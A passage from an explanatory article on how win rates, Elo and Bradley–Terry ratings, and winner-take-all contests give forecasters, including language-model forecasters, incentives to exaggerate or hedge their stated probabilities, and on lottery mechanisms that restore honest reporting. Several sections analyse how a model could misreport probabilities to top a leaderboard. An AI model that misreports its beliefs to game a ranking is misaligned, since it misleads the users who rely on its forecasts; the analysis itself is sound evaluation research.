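| 100% | 19 | 7% | 0.40 |

On a single question, a report of 100% would have been as good as any other above 50%. Here it is a terrible choice.

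The number of questions can also change whether it is better to report just above or just below the reference. In the earlier example, with a belief of 40% and a reference of 20%, reporting 19% gave the best chance of winning on a single question. Over 25 such questions, reporting 19% wins only 1% of the time, because it needs four or fewer events to happen when the forecaster expects ten. Reporting the honest 40% wins 85% of the time, and reporting 21% wins 97% of the time.

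The same incentive exists when the forecasts differ across questions. Let dᵢ = pᵢ − cᵢ be the forecaster's disagreement with the rival on question i, and suppose the forecaster moves only a fraction s of the way from the rival's forecast to its own belief. It then wins the task if

Σ dᵢ(yᵢ − cᵢ) > (s/2)·Σ dᵢ².

The left side doesn't depend on s. An honest forecaster has s = 1, while one who copies the rival's forecast and adjusts it slightly in the right direction has s near zero, so the left side only has to exceed a number close to zero. Copying is easy if the rival is a market with public prices.

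An honest report wins more often on longer tasks, but it is still not the best report against a single rival. If a model believes 60% and its rival reports 50%, reporting 60% wins about 85% of the time over 101 questions and 98% over 401, while reporting just above 50% wins about 98% of the time over 101 questions and almost 100% over 401. Having several rivals with different reports also weakens the incentive to copy, since a model that stays close to one rival loses to others whose reports are nearer the truth. In a very long task, an accurate forecaster who reports honestly is closest to ȳ and beats everyone.

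### HELM's mean win rate

The best-known win rate for language models comes from HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) tested 30 models on a range of tasks, called scenarios, and measured both accuracy and calibration error. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) studied a later version that ranked 37 models by *mean win rate* over 16 core scenarios. A model's win rate on a scenario is the share of other models it beats, and HELM averages these shares across scenarios. Perlitz and colleagues call this a variant of the Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank.

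HELM's ranking mostly compared the quality of answers, not stated probabilities, so it offered little direct reward for misreporting them. But it had another weakness, common to all win rates, because a model's score depended on which other models took part. In the following example, model C is a slightly weaker version of model B.

| Model | Rank on tasks 1–3 | Rank on tasks 4–5 | Win rate without C | Win rate with C |
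|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 2 | 1 | 40% | 70% |
| C | 3 | 2 | not entered | 20% |

Adding C puts B ahead of A, although neither A's scores nor B's have changed. Perlitz and colleagues found this in real data from HELM, where the top two models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the comparison included the weaker Cohere Medium. They expect such cases to be common because developers often release one model in several sizes. They also point out that a developer could push a model to the top by entering many near-copies of it, each with one extra mistake per scenario.

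Later HELM leaderboards use mean scores. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) does so, as does the group's HELM Long Context leaderboard from the same year, so adding a model no longer changes the others' scores. (HELM itself is now winding down. According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* documentation, it entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026.)

The choice between the two methods matters. Recomputing the Long Context results as mean win rates leaves GPT-4.1 first, but GPT-4.1 mini drops from second to fifth and Llama 4 Maverick rises from fifth to second:

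| Model | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 70% |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 72% |

The mean isn't obviously fairer than the win rate. Scores on the summarization task run only from 0.110 to 0.176, while those on a multiple-choice task about novels run from 0.72 to 0.97. Summarization therefore has little effect on the mean, but it counts as much as any other task in the win rate.

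### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

Many leaderboards convert wins and losses into ratings. The Elo system, which comes from chess, updates a rating after each comparison:

new rating = old rating + K·(S − E).

After each comparison, a forecaster's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, E is the result that the current ratings predict, and K sets the size of the steps. Since E is fixed before the comparison, a forecaster maximizes its expected rating gain by maximizing its chance of winning. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a base K of 32. With that value, if two forecasters have equal ratings and one reports 20% while the other believes 40%, the second loses 3.2 points on average by reporting 40% and gains 3.2 on average by reporting 19%.

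The Bradley–Terry model gives each entrant a strength θ and sets the probability that i beats j at 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). The evaluator chooses the strengths that best fit all the results at once. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) notes that this makes the ratings independent of the order of the comparisons, unlike Elo ratings.

Replacing win rates with average ranks or Bradley–Terry strengths doesn't restore the incentive to report probabilities honestly. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) prove in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 time series forecasting tasks, that all three put models in the same order if every model faces the same tasks. With M models, the win rate equals 1 − (average rank − 1)/(M − 1), so a better average rank means a higher win rate. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry strengths make each model's predicted number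 of wins equal its actual number, so a model with more wins gets a higher strength.

If models face different questions or opponents, Bradley–Terry ratings can rank them differently from win rates, because the ratings adjust for the strength of the opposition. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, recommends the ratings partly for this reason. But they still treat a narrow win the same as a large one.

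Ratings do little harm if every item is scored as right or wrong. If aⱼ is 1 when model j answers an item correctly and 0 otherwise, model j's result against model k on that item, with ties counted as half, is ½ + (aⱼ − aₖ)/2. The average win rate is then accuracy on a different scale. This probably explains why the ratings of DiagnosticIQ's 29 models have a correlation of 0.993 with their accuracy. Ratings add an incentive to misreport only when the items are scored on something finer than right or wrong, such as probabilities.

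### Head-to-head ratings on forecasting leaderboards

Chen and colleagues' own evaluation rates 23 systems, each combining a language model with an agent framework, on probability forecasts for events due to resolve the next day. On each multiple-choice question, the system with the lower Brier score wins. Questions with numerical answers use the weighted interval score, which penalizes both wide intervals and intervals that miss the outcome. The headline number is a Bradley–Terry rating computed from these wins, with half the weight on each kind of question. Two systems tie only if their scores agree to about ten significant digits.

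On a question with two options, this is the same as the case above with a field of opponents, so reporting certainty gives the best expected result. Chen and colleagues argue that their system, Branchus, has well-calibrated probabilities. The rating alone couldn't show this, but their Brier scores give it some support.

Their results show how far wins and averages can diverge. The table compares three pairs of systems.

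| System | Brier score (lower is better) | Relative interval score (lower is better) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAS with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.340 | 0.823 | 55.9 |
| Branchus with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.341 | 0.835 | 56.4 |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.346 | 0.909 | 53.4 |
| ReAct with Qwen3.8-Max | 0.346 | 0.913 | 47.9 |
| MAS with Claude-Opus-4.6 | 0.376 | 1.105 | 41.6 |
| MiroFlow with GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.370 | 4.152 | 40.7 |

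In the first pair, MAS is better on both averages but has the lower rating. The second pair has nearly identical averages but ratings 5.5 points apart. In the third, one system's interval score is almost four times as bad as the other's, but its rating is less than a point lower. A developer who tuned a system to this rating would have a reason to prefer frequent small wins and occasional large losses. These results don't show that any system exaggerated its probabilities, since an honest forecaster can also produce that pattern.

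The FutureX leaderboard also uses Bradley–Terry ratings, fitted to weekly head-to-head results over a sliding window. *FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark as a live test of AI agents. The agents answer with choices, rankings and numbers, so the results above for stated probabilities may not apply directly. On August 17, 2026, the fourth-placed entry had a higher average score (51.93) than the second (51.71) and third (51.67). But the entrants had taken part for different numbers of weeks, and a rating can legitimately correct for harder weeks.

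Prophet Arena, which tests models on prediction-market questions, ranks them by average Brier score. It also offers what Li (2025) calls a generalized Bradley–Terry model in *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets*. This model treats an event's possible outcomes as opponents, and each forecaster adds its strength to the two sides in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. Li says the team hasn't thoroughly explored the method's statistical properties.

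As Li describes it, the method appears to reward hedging. For a yes-or-no question, a forecaster with strength θ who reports q adds (2q − 1)·θ to the lead of "yes" over "no". If the forecaster moves every report halfway to 50%, the fitting procedure can reproduce the same predictions by doubling θ. Suppose a single model reports 70% for the answer it favors and is right 70% of the time. Its fitted strength is 2.1, but would be 4.2 if it had reported 60% each time. A penalty on large strengths would limit this effect, but Li's description doesn't include one.

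### When a win rate is worth using

The best argument for win rates is that they don't require a common scale. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* points out that leading models score between 0.5 and 0.8 on GPQA, a science test, and between 0.4 and 0.99 on HumanEval, a coding test. An average of the two depends partly on how spread out each test's scores are. Perlitz and colleagues add that comparisons are especially useful when people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to grade one.

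This argument is much weaker for probability forecasts. Brier scores for yes-or-no questions already share a scale, so converting them into wins discards the margins without solving any problem. Honest reporting is optimal because of those margins. Subtracting a reference forecast's score, as described in the section on averages, keeps them and still shows who did better.

Shchur and colleagues acknowledge that win rates ignore the size of each win and change as new models are added, and they also report a skill score. On their benchmark, the statistical method AutoETS has a slightly higher win rate than the machine learning method LightGBM (33.0% against 31.8%), but its typical error is 27% larger than a simple baseline's, while LightGBM's is 21% smaller. A reader who saw only the win rates would choose the worse method for most purposes.

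For a mixture of tasks, an evaluator can often find a common scale that doesn't depend on the results. Before averaging within a task, fev-bench divides the errors on each time series by how much that series varied from season to season in the past. This divisor is known before anyone makes a forecast, so it acts as a fixed weight and doesn't change which forecast is best to report. Chen and colleagues subtract the average Brier score of all systems on a question from each system's score, though only as a diagnostic. If systems were ranked by that difference, honest reporting would remain optimal on the multiple-choice questions, and adding another system wouldn't change the order of the systems already there.

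## Competing for first place

Many forecasting contests give a prize only to the forecaster with the best total score. A forecaster who wants that prize should maximize the chance of having the best total, and the reports that do this can differ from the reports that maximize the expected total. Witkowski and colleagues list several such contests. Netflix offered $1 million to the team whose algorithm best predicted how users would rate movies, and the Good Judgment team gave "superforecaster" status to the top 2% of its forecasters. A developer who releases only the highest-scoring of several models is running a similar contest.

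A forecaster can have a respectable win rate and no chance of coming first. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event whose true probability is 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob scores best if the event happens and Charlie scores best if it doesn't, so Alice always comes second, although only her forecast is correct. Her win rate is 50% because she always beats one of the two, but her chance of first place is zero. She can raise that chance to 50% by reporting 0% or 100%.

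### Exaggerating to beat one rival

In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and expects the only rival to report 90%. An honest report would win only if the event doesn't happen, so the forecaster sees a 20% chance of winning. Reporting anything above 90% raises that chance to 80%, because the forecaster would then win if the event happens.

Most forecasters presumably care about accuracy as well as winning. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models this as a game between two forecasters predicting one event. Each forecaster's payoff combines a proper score with a bonus for doing better than the other, and a parameter sets the balance between them. The paper considers both a rival who reports honestly and one who also wants to win, and finds that a competitive forecaster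 should typically exaggerate their probability toward 0 or 1.

Even a small bonus for winning can reward exaggeration. In the example above, raising the reported probability from 80% to just over 90% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01 but increases the chance of winning by 60 percentage points. Exaggerating therefore improves the model's expected result if the bonus is worth more than 0.017 Brier points.

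If the forecaster is unsure what the rival will report, the exaggeration is more gradual. In a simplified version of the game, the payoff is 1 minus the Brier score, plus 0.2 for winning. Each forecaster thinks the other's belief is equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 90%, whatever the outcome. For a forecaster who believes 80%, the best report against an honest rival is 87.5%. If both exaggerate, the equilibrium report for that belief is about 86%. The report is lower because a rival's exaggeration spreads the rival's possible reports over a wider range, so each extra point of exaggeration adds less to the chance of winning. A forecaster who believes 50% has no reason to misreport in either case.

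A decision maker who knows the forecasters' incentives can partly correct for their misreporting. In the simplified game, for example, they can infer a belief of 80% from a report of 86%. Lichtendahl and Winkler derive such corrections for their own model, but a decision maker rarely knows how much each forecaster cares about winning.

### When exaggerated forecasts make a better average

An organizer who only wants a good crowd forecast may even benefit from the exaggeration. *The wisdom of competitive crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2013), cited by Witkowski and colleagues, models forecasters who each have some public and some private information. In that model, a plain average of the reports is more accurate when the forecasters exaggerate to win than when they are honest.

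For example, suppose five forecasters start from 50%, and each sees a separate clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Four clues point to yes and one to no. If the forecasters are honest, four report 70% and one reports 30%, for an average of 62%. The five clues together support 93%. The average is lower because each report reflects only one clue, and averaging doesn't add up the evidence. If the forecasters exaggerate to 90% and 10%, the average is 74%, which is still too low but closer.

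This argument favors exaggeration only if the organizer uses a simple average. An organizer who knows that the clues are independent can add the log odds of the honest reports and get exactly 93%. Witkowski and colleagues make the same point about real crowds, where methods that extremise the average or combine log odds consistently outperform simple averaging and can use honest reports. Exaggeration also doesn't help a reader who relies on one forecaster's number.

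### Contests with many questions

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that the incentive to misreport does not necessarily fade as a contest gets longer. Many people assume that it does, a belief the paper calls folklore.

When rivals' forecasts are very similar, a forecaster can greatly improve their chance of winning by reporting something slightly different. Suppose 100 forecasters all correctly believe that each of 100 independent events has a 70% chance of happening. If everyone reports 70%, they all tie and each has a 1% chance of winning the draw for the prize. A forecaster who reports 71% on every question while the others stay at 70% wins outright if at least 71 events happen, which has a probability of 46%. Reporting 69% gives a 45% chance. Either misreport worsens the expected Brier score by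 only 0.0001. Everyone has the same incentive, so they will not all keep reporting 70%.

A forecaster who is far ahead has the opposite incentive, to move closer to the rivals. In Monroe and colleagues' main example, one forecaster knows which way each of many biased coins leans, while the rivals know nothing and report 50%. If each coin lands on its favored side 90% of the time, reporting 70% for that side beats the rivals whenever an honest 90% would, and in some other cases too. Monroe and colleagues prove that this hedging beats near-honest reporting for any number of coins, as long as the rivals stay close to 50%. The contest therefore has no equilibrium in which all forecasters report close to their true beliefs.

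Hedging barely improves the chance of winning in this example. With 32 coins, the honest forecaster already wins 99.9% of the time, and hedging raises that to over 99.999%. It also worsens the expected Brier score by 0.04, so anyone who cared even slightly about accuracy would stay honest. Hedging matters more when the lead is less secure. In the previous section's example, the forecaster believed 60% and the rival reported 50% on each of 25 questions. Reporting a probability very close to the rival's raised the forecaster's chance of winning from 73% to 85%.

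As with a medal threshold, a more variable score helps a forecaster who is well behind and hurts one who is well ahead. Between these extremes, the chance of winning rises almost linearly with the forecaster's expected lead, so maximizing the chance of winning is nearly the same as maximizing the expected score.

Monroe and colleagues use this to prove that two forecasters will both report close to their beliefs if each thinks their chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80% and is unsure enough about the other's reports and the outcomes. The bound on their misreporting only halves each time the number of questions rises sixteenfold. But a longer contest makes the stronger forecaster more likely to win, so the assumption that both have a real chance eventually fails.

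When a contest has more than two strong forecasters, each has to beat the best of the others, so even a very good forecaster expects to trail the eventual leader and has a reason to take risks. Monroe and colleagues therefore expect skilled forecasters in large contests to exaggerate their probabilities. They suggest showing less on the leaderboard during a contest, since forecasters misreport most when they know they are far ahead or far behind.

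### What successful contestants say they did

Some contestants have described doing this deliberately. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, runs an annual contest to predict games in the US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf won in 2017 and explained his method in an interview quoted by Witkowski and colleagues. He modeled the probability of each team winning each game, modeled what the other contestants were likely to submit, and then searched for the entry with the highest chance of a top-five finish. Witkowski and colleagues consider this a second drawback of such contests, because contestants spend time predicting their rivals that they could have spent improving their forecasts.

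The blog Astral Codex Ten ran a contest in which 508 people gave probabilities for 71 questions about 2022. In Astral Codex Ten's *Who predicted 2022* (2023), the winner, Ryan Kupyn, described designing the entry to maximize the chance of winning. Kupyn looked for outcomes that were fairly likely but that few other contestants would predict. Kupyn thought people were underrating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices. So Kupyn raised the probabilities on all the linked questions above what each seemed to deserve in isolation. Kupyn thought the entry would have done much worse than average if Russia hadn't invaded.

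This strategy exploits correlation by exaggerating probabilities on questions that depend on the same event. That makes the total score much more variable, which a contestant needs to beat 507 others. When the questions are unrelated, the gains and losses from exaggerating partly average out.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, had entered under a long pseudonym explaining that his predictions were deliberately overconfident. According to the entry form, there was no strategic advantage to giving dishonest predictions. In the pseudonym, he called this "totally false" because the prize went to the winner, not to everyone with a good expected score.

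These accounts show that capable people do misreport to win contests. They are much weaker evidence that the strategy works, because contestants who gambled and finished near the bottom had no reason to give interviews.

### How often the best forecaster wins

Luck plays a large part in who wins even if nobody misreports. Lopez and Matthews (2014), in *Building an NCAA mens basketball predictive model and quantifying its success*, tried to separate skill from chance in their own entry to an earlier Kaggle basketball contest, which attracted more than 400 submissions for a $15,000 prize. They simulated the tournament under different assumed probabilities for each game. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, studied the question more generally and found that the most accurate forecasters may almost never win.

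Aldous simulated a contest with 300 forecasters and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each forecaster reported the true probability plus or minus a fixed error σ, with the sign chosen at random for each question. σ ranged evenly across the forecasters from 0 to 30 percentage points. The forecaster with the lowest total squared error won.

In a contest between two of these forecasters, the more accurate one usually won. A forecaster with errors of 10 points beat one with errors of 20 points 92% of the time. A perfect forecaster had a 73% chance of beating one with errors of 5 points, which still looks reasonable. But when all 300 competed, the most likely winner ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won.

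This happens because the best forecasters all give nearly the same reports and get nearly the same score, so together they have about as much chance of winning as one person. The less accurate forecasters make different errors from one another, and in a large field some of them will happen to err toward the actual outcome on most questions.

Aldous gives a simpler case where all 100 true probabilities are 50%. A perfect forecaster always has a total of 25. A rival who reports 40% or 60% at random expects a worse total of 26 but has about a 15% chance of beating 25. These chances are independent across rivals, so the perfect forecaster comes first about one time in five against ten of them and about one time in a hundred against thirty.

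The result depends on how good the best forecasters are. When Aldous raised every forecaster's error by 5, 10 or 15 points, the more accurate ones soon became more likely to win again, though less reliably than one might expect. Aldous also notes that the simulated errors are independent across people, while real forecasters read the same news and tend to err in the same direction. Real contests may therefore have fewer lucky outliers than the simulation. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that with enough questions the top score identifies the best forecaster, even if the contestants misreport. This is compatible with Aldous's result, because 100 questions may be too few to identify the best of 300 forecasters.

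### Why a fixed rule for choosing the winner can't ensure honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that changing the formula for picking the winner cannot fix the incentives if the formula is deterministic, meaning that the reports and outcomes completely determine who wins. Under any such formula, a forecaster can misreport in at least one situation without lowering their chance of winning.

The proof is a counting argument. In a contest with one yes-or-no question and the rivals' reports fixed at 50%, any report a forecaster makes has one of four results: the forecaster wins whatever the answer is, wins only if it is yes, wins only if it is no, or never wins. Among any five different reports, at least two must therefore give the same result. A forecaster who believes one of those two probabilities has the same chance of winning by reporting the other, so honesty isn't strictly better.

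With m questions there are 2^m possible combinations of answers, and so 2^(2^m) possible sets of combinations in which a forecaster wins. That number is finite for any m, while the number of possible reports is infinite.

The theorem rules out only strict incentives. A contest that always gives the prize to the same person never rewards misreporting, but it gives nobody a reason to be honest. For every small misreport to lower the chance of winning, that chance has to change gradually with the report, which requires some randomness in the choice of winner.

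### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues' Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF, gives each forecaster a chance of winning that depends on their score. It adapts a payment rule from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, which pays forecasters according to how far their own score exceeds the others' average. For one question and n forecasters, forecaster i's chance of winning is the share already described in the section on rescaled scores:

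fᵢ = (1/n)·(1 + Rᵢ − average R of the others),

where R is a strictly proper score between 0 and 1, with higher scores better. Using 1 minus the Brier score for R, the lottery works as follows for three forecasters:

| Report | Score if yes | Chance of prize if yes | Score if no | Chance of prize if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.96 | 42.8% | 0.36 | 19.5% |
| 60% | 0.84 | 36.8% | 0.64 | 33.5% |
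| 30% | 0.51 | 20.3% | 0.91 | 47.0% |

Once the outcome is known, the organizer draws the winner using the chances in the matching column. If the first forecaster believes 80% and reports it, their chance of winning is 0.8 × 42.8% + 0.2 × 19.5% = 38.2%. Reporting 100% would lower it to 36.8%. Honest reporting is best for the same reason it is when an evaluator subtracts a reference forecast's score. This holds whatever the forecaster's attitude to risk, because there is only one prize and a higher chance of winning it is always better.

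In the earlier contest, where a forecaster believes 80% and the rival reports 90%, ELF gives the forecaster a 50.5% chance of winning with an honest report and less than 50% with any report above 90%. Exaggerating no longer helps, but the lottery also barely distinguishes between the two forecasters.

When there are several questions, ELF averages each forecaster's chance of winning across them. This is equivalent to choosing one question at random and running the lottery on it alone. Honest reporting remains optimal even if the questions are correlated, and the most accurate forecaster always has the best chance of winning. But with n forecasters, no one's chance can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 wins at most 2% of the time, however many questions there are.

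I-ELF, the version for independent questions, fixes this by holding a separate lottery for each question:

1. For every question, the organizer calculates the chances fᵢ and draws one forecaster, who gets a point.
2. The forecaster with the most points wins the prize, and the organizer breaks ties at random.

If there is more than one question, the scores must stay strictly below 1 so that every forecaster always has some chance of winning each point. An honest report gives forecasters their best chance of winning each point and reduces every rival's chance equally, so it also gives them their best chance of winning the prize.

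As the number of questions grows, the chance that I-ELF picks the most accurate forecaster approaches 100%. Suppose every event has an 80% chance of happening, one forecaster reports 80%, and the only rival reports 50%. The better forecaster then has a 54.5% chance of winning each point. The table compares I-ELF with choosing the forecaster with the top score, assuming both forecasters keep the same reports.

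| Questions | Chance that I-ELF picks the better forecaster | Chance that the top score does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5% | 80% |
| 11 | 62% | 84% |
| 101 | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 1,001 | 99.8% | almost 100% |

I-ELF guarantees honesty only if information about one question doesn't help a forecaster predict the others. Suppose a competition includes three versions of the same question. A forecaster believes the event has a 60% chance of happening, and the only rival reports 90% on all three. If the event happens, the contest for points will be close, and a slightly higher report could easily decide it. If it doesn't happen, the rival will probably lose anyway. The forecaster therefore does best to give the first case more weight, and the single report that gives the best chance of winning is about 64%.

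Correlation between outcomes also limits how reliably any contest can identify the best forecaster. If every question is a copy of the first, more questions add no information about who is best, and Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule can then guarantee finding the best forecaster. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) points out that asking the questions in sequence helps, because forecasters can use earlier outcomes in each new report.

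### How many questions a lottery needs

Witkowski and colleagues' original guarantee for I-ELF requires a number of questions that grows roughly with the square of n, the number of forecasters. Frongillo and colleagues prove that I-ELF needs far fewer questions, growing roughly in proportion to n, and that this growth rate can't be improved much further. Even a perfect forecaster in a large field of terrible ones has only a 2/n chance of winning each point. The others each have a chance slightly under 1/n, and one of them is likely to finish first by luck if the contest is short.

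They also propose a lottery based on *multiplicative weights*, a standard method in machine learning, in which each forecaster's chance of winning is proportional to e^(ηT), where T is the forecaster's total score and η is a number the organizer chooses. A small η makes the contest close to an even draw, and a very large η makes it close to picking the top scorer. Honesty is only approximately optimal. For η below 0.25, any report more than 4η away from the forecaster's belief gives a lower chance of winning than some closer report. The proof assumes that forecasters regard the questions as independent and wouldn't change their beliefs if they saw the others' reports.

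The table applies the published bounds to a goal of choosing, with 95% probability, a forecaster whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best on the Brier scale. (The original I-ELF bound assumes that the best forecaster leads by at least 0.1.)

| Method | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 442 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score, if everyone is honest | 1,060 | 1,520 | 1,820 |
| I-ELF, original bound | 95,000 | 16 million | 380 million |
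| I-ELF, improved bound | 30,000 | 444,000 | 2.3 million |
| Multiplicative weights | 120,000 | 166,000 | 196,000 |

These numbers are sufficient in the worst case, and many contests would need fewer questions. Frongillo and colleagues conclude that strategic behavior raises the number of questions needed by at most a constant factor, because the number multiplicative weights needs grows with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, as it does for any method. But in their bounds that constant factor is about 100. To meet the goal in the table, η has to be 0.0025. Misreporting by more than one percentage point then never helps a forecaster, but a short contest picks its winner almost at random. Multiplicative weights has an advantage over I-ELF only when there are many forecasters. With the two forecasters in the I-ELF example, it picks the better one only 56% of the time after 1,001 questions,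 compared with 99.8% for I-ELF.

The last column matches the 2017 Kaggle contest, which had 442 forecasters. Frongillo and colleagues count it as equivalent to 2,278 yes-or-no questions. Even that is too high, because 2,278 is the number of possible pairings of 68 teams, and a knockout tournament between them has only 67 games. An accuracy gap of 0.1 is also very large. The superforecasters' lead over the market on ForecastBench was less than 0.02, and under all these bounds, detecting a gap one-tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many questions.

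### Why organizers rarely use lotteries

Witkowski and colleagues give good reasons for offering a single prize instead of paying everyone by score. A $1 million prize attracts far more publicity than thousands of small payments, and one transfer is cheaper and legally simpler than many. ELF and I-ELF also award one prize, so these reasons don't count against them, and organizers who reject lotteries must have other objections.

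One objection to a lottery is that it gives forecasters little reason to work hard. In an ELF contest with 100 entrants, someone who matches the others' average score has a 1% chance of winning, and someone who beats it by 0.05, a strong performance, has a 1.05% chance. With a $50,000 prize, that difference adds $25 to expected winnings. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, a 2020 post that recommends lotteries for contests with few questions, acknowledges this difficulty. If the chances of winning are too equal, contestants may just copy the crowd's forecast, and if the chances favor the leaders too strongly, contestants again have a reason to misreport their probabilities.

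Many contests would also have to change their scoring rule. ELF requires a score with a fixed minimum, which the log score lacks, and Metaculus and Astral Codex Ten both use forms of the log score. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no strictly honest contest can always favor the forecaster with the better expected log score, provided that the contest treats all forecasters alike and their chances of winning vary smoothly with their reports.

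A commenter replying to the 2020 post on behalf of Metaculus called a lottery a good fix for a contest with too few questions but wasn't sure about it in general. The commenter said that paying people in proportion to their scores was too close to betting to be legally safe. Metaculus planned instead to ask enough questions that extreme forecasts would have almost no chance of winning, and thought more than 20 was probably enough. That estimate seems optimistic, since Kupyn later won a 71-question contest with a deliberately risky entry. Metaculus has since moved to prizes proportional to a squared score, which spread the money among many entrants and reduce the incentive to gamble.

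Organizers may also want the top scorer to win. Another commenter recalled an event that announced a prize drawn at random, with odds that depended on scores, and also gave an unannounced prize to the top scorer. Keeping the second prize secret avoided the incentive to misreport probabilities, but that would be hard to repeat with the same contestants.

A lottery doesn't encourage contestants to share what they know, either. Sempere and Lawsen quote a top-ten Metaculus forecaster who realized it was better not to share and began commenting less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. In a tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize, the organizers resorted to requiring at least three comments from each participant. ELF subtracts the others' average score, so helping a rival still lowers a forecaster's own chance of the prize. Sempere and Lawsen's 2020 post suggests paying a group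 for the accuracy of its joint forecast, which would reward members for sharing information but not identify the best individual.

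## Picking the best of many models on a leaderboard

A leaderboard can favor misreporting even if no model or developer is trying to come first. Some models exaggerate their probabilities, perhaps because of a quirk in training, and this makes their scores more variable. When a leaderboard has many models, the top score is likely to come from one whose exaggerated probabilities happened to be right, and users tend to choose the top model. An exaggerating model can come first most easily when many questions depend on the same event.

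### A hundred questions about one election

Suppose a leaderboard has 100 yes-or-no questions about next year's politics, and the answer to every question depends only on whether party A or party B wins the same election. Each party has a 50% chance of winning. An honest model reports 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25, whoever wins. Another model answers every question with 0% or 100%, as if party A were certain to win.

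| Model | Average score if A wins | Average score if B wins | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Certain that A wins | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Certain that B wins | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Gives A 51% | 0.2401 | 0.2601 | 0.2501 |

If all the other models are honest, the model that reports 100% for A tops the leaderboard half the time, although its expected score is twice as bad as theirs. If another model reports 100% for B, one of the two always gets a perfect score and ranks above every honest model.

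Giving A only 51% is enough for a model to beat honest competitors half the time. But when several models exaggerate, the one that exaggerates most in the right direction wins, so picking the top model tends to pick the one with the most exaggerated probabilities.

Correlation doesn't affect expected averages, so a model that guessed with certainty on 100 unrelated even-odds questions would also have an expected average score of 0.50. But to beat an honest model, it would have to guess at least 76 correctly, which has a less than one in a million chance of happening, whereas with a single election it needs only one correct guess.

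### A formal version with a hidden coin

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* applies this argument to language models. In its example, a system forecasts in September 2024 what will happen in 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. An honest forecaster would estimate the probability under each possible winner of the presidential election and average the two. A forecaster maximizing its chance of an outstanding score would instead assume the same winner in every forecast, which could be the more likely winner or the one whose presidency would be easier to predict.

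The paper's appendix gives a formal model in which the shared event changes the probability of each answer but doesn't determine it. Someone flips a hidden fair coin. If it lands heads, each of N later flips has a 2/3 chance of heads, and if it lands tails, each has a 1/3 chance. The honest probability of heads for any later flip is 50%. The table shows three forecasters' expected log scores per flip (higher is better).

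| Report for every flip | Hidden coin lands heads | Hidden coin lands tails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best expected score overall, but once the hidden coin has landed, either way, its expected score is only second best. It can still come first if the later flips split fairly evenly. The chance of this is 14% with 10 flips, 4% with 100 and less than 0.1% with 400. Adding questions lowers the honest forecaster's chance of coming first because each one reveals more about the same hidden coin.

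### Whether current models do this

The appendix proves that a leaderboard can favor such bets, but it doesn't show that any language model makes them. The paper calls it unclear whether they do, because language models often give inconsistent answers to related questions. A model that implicitly favors party A on one question and party B on the next isn't making a single large bet.

Later studies haven't settled the matter. Three tests on the 2026 soccer World Cup found that leading models behaved much alike, rather than taking opposite sides of a bet. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the probabilities from seven models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.943, and none of the 21 pairwise differences in performance was statistically significant over 104 matches. The four models in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) favored the same result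 in 92% of matches. *WorldCup Arena* (2026) found that the scores of six models rose and fell together over the tournament. However, soccer matches are mostly separate events, so these studies are a weak test of whether models bet on an event that affects many questions. Similar models could also all be making the same bet.

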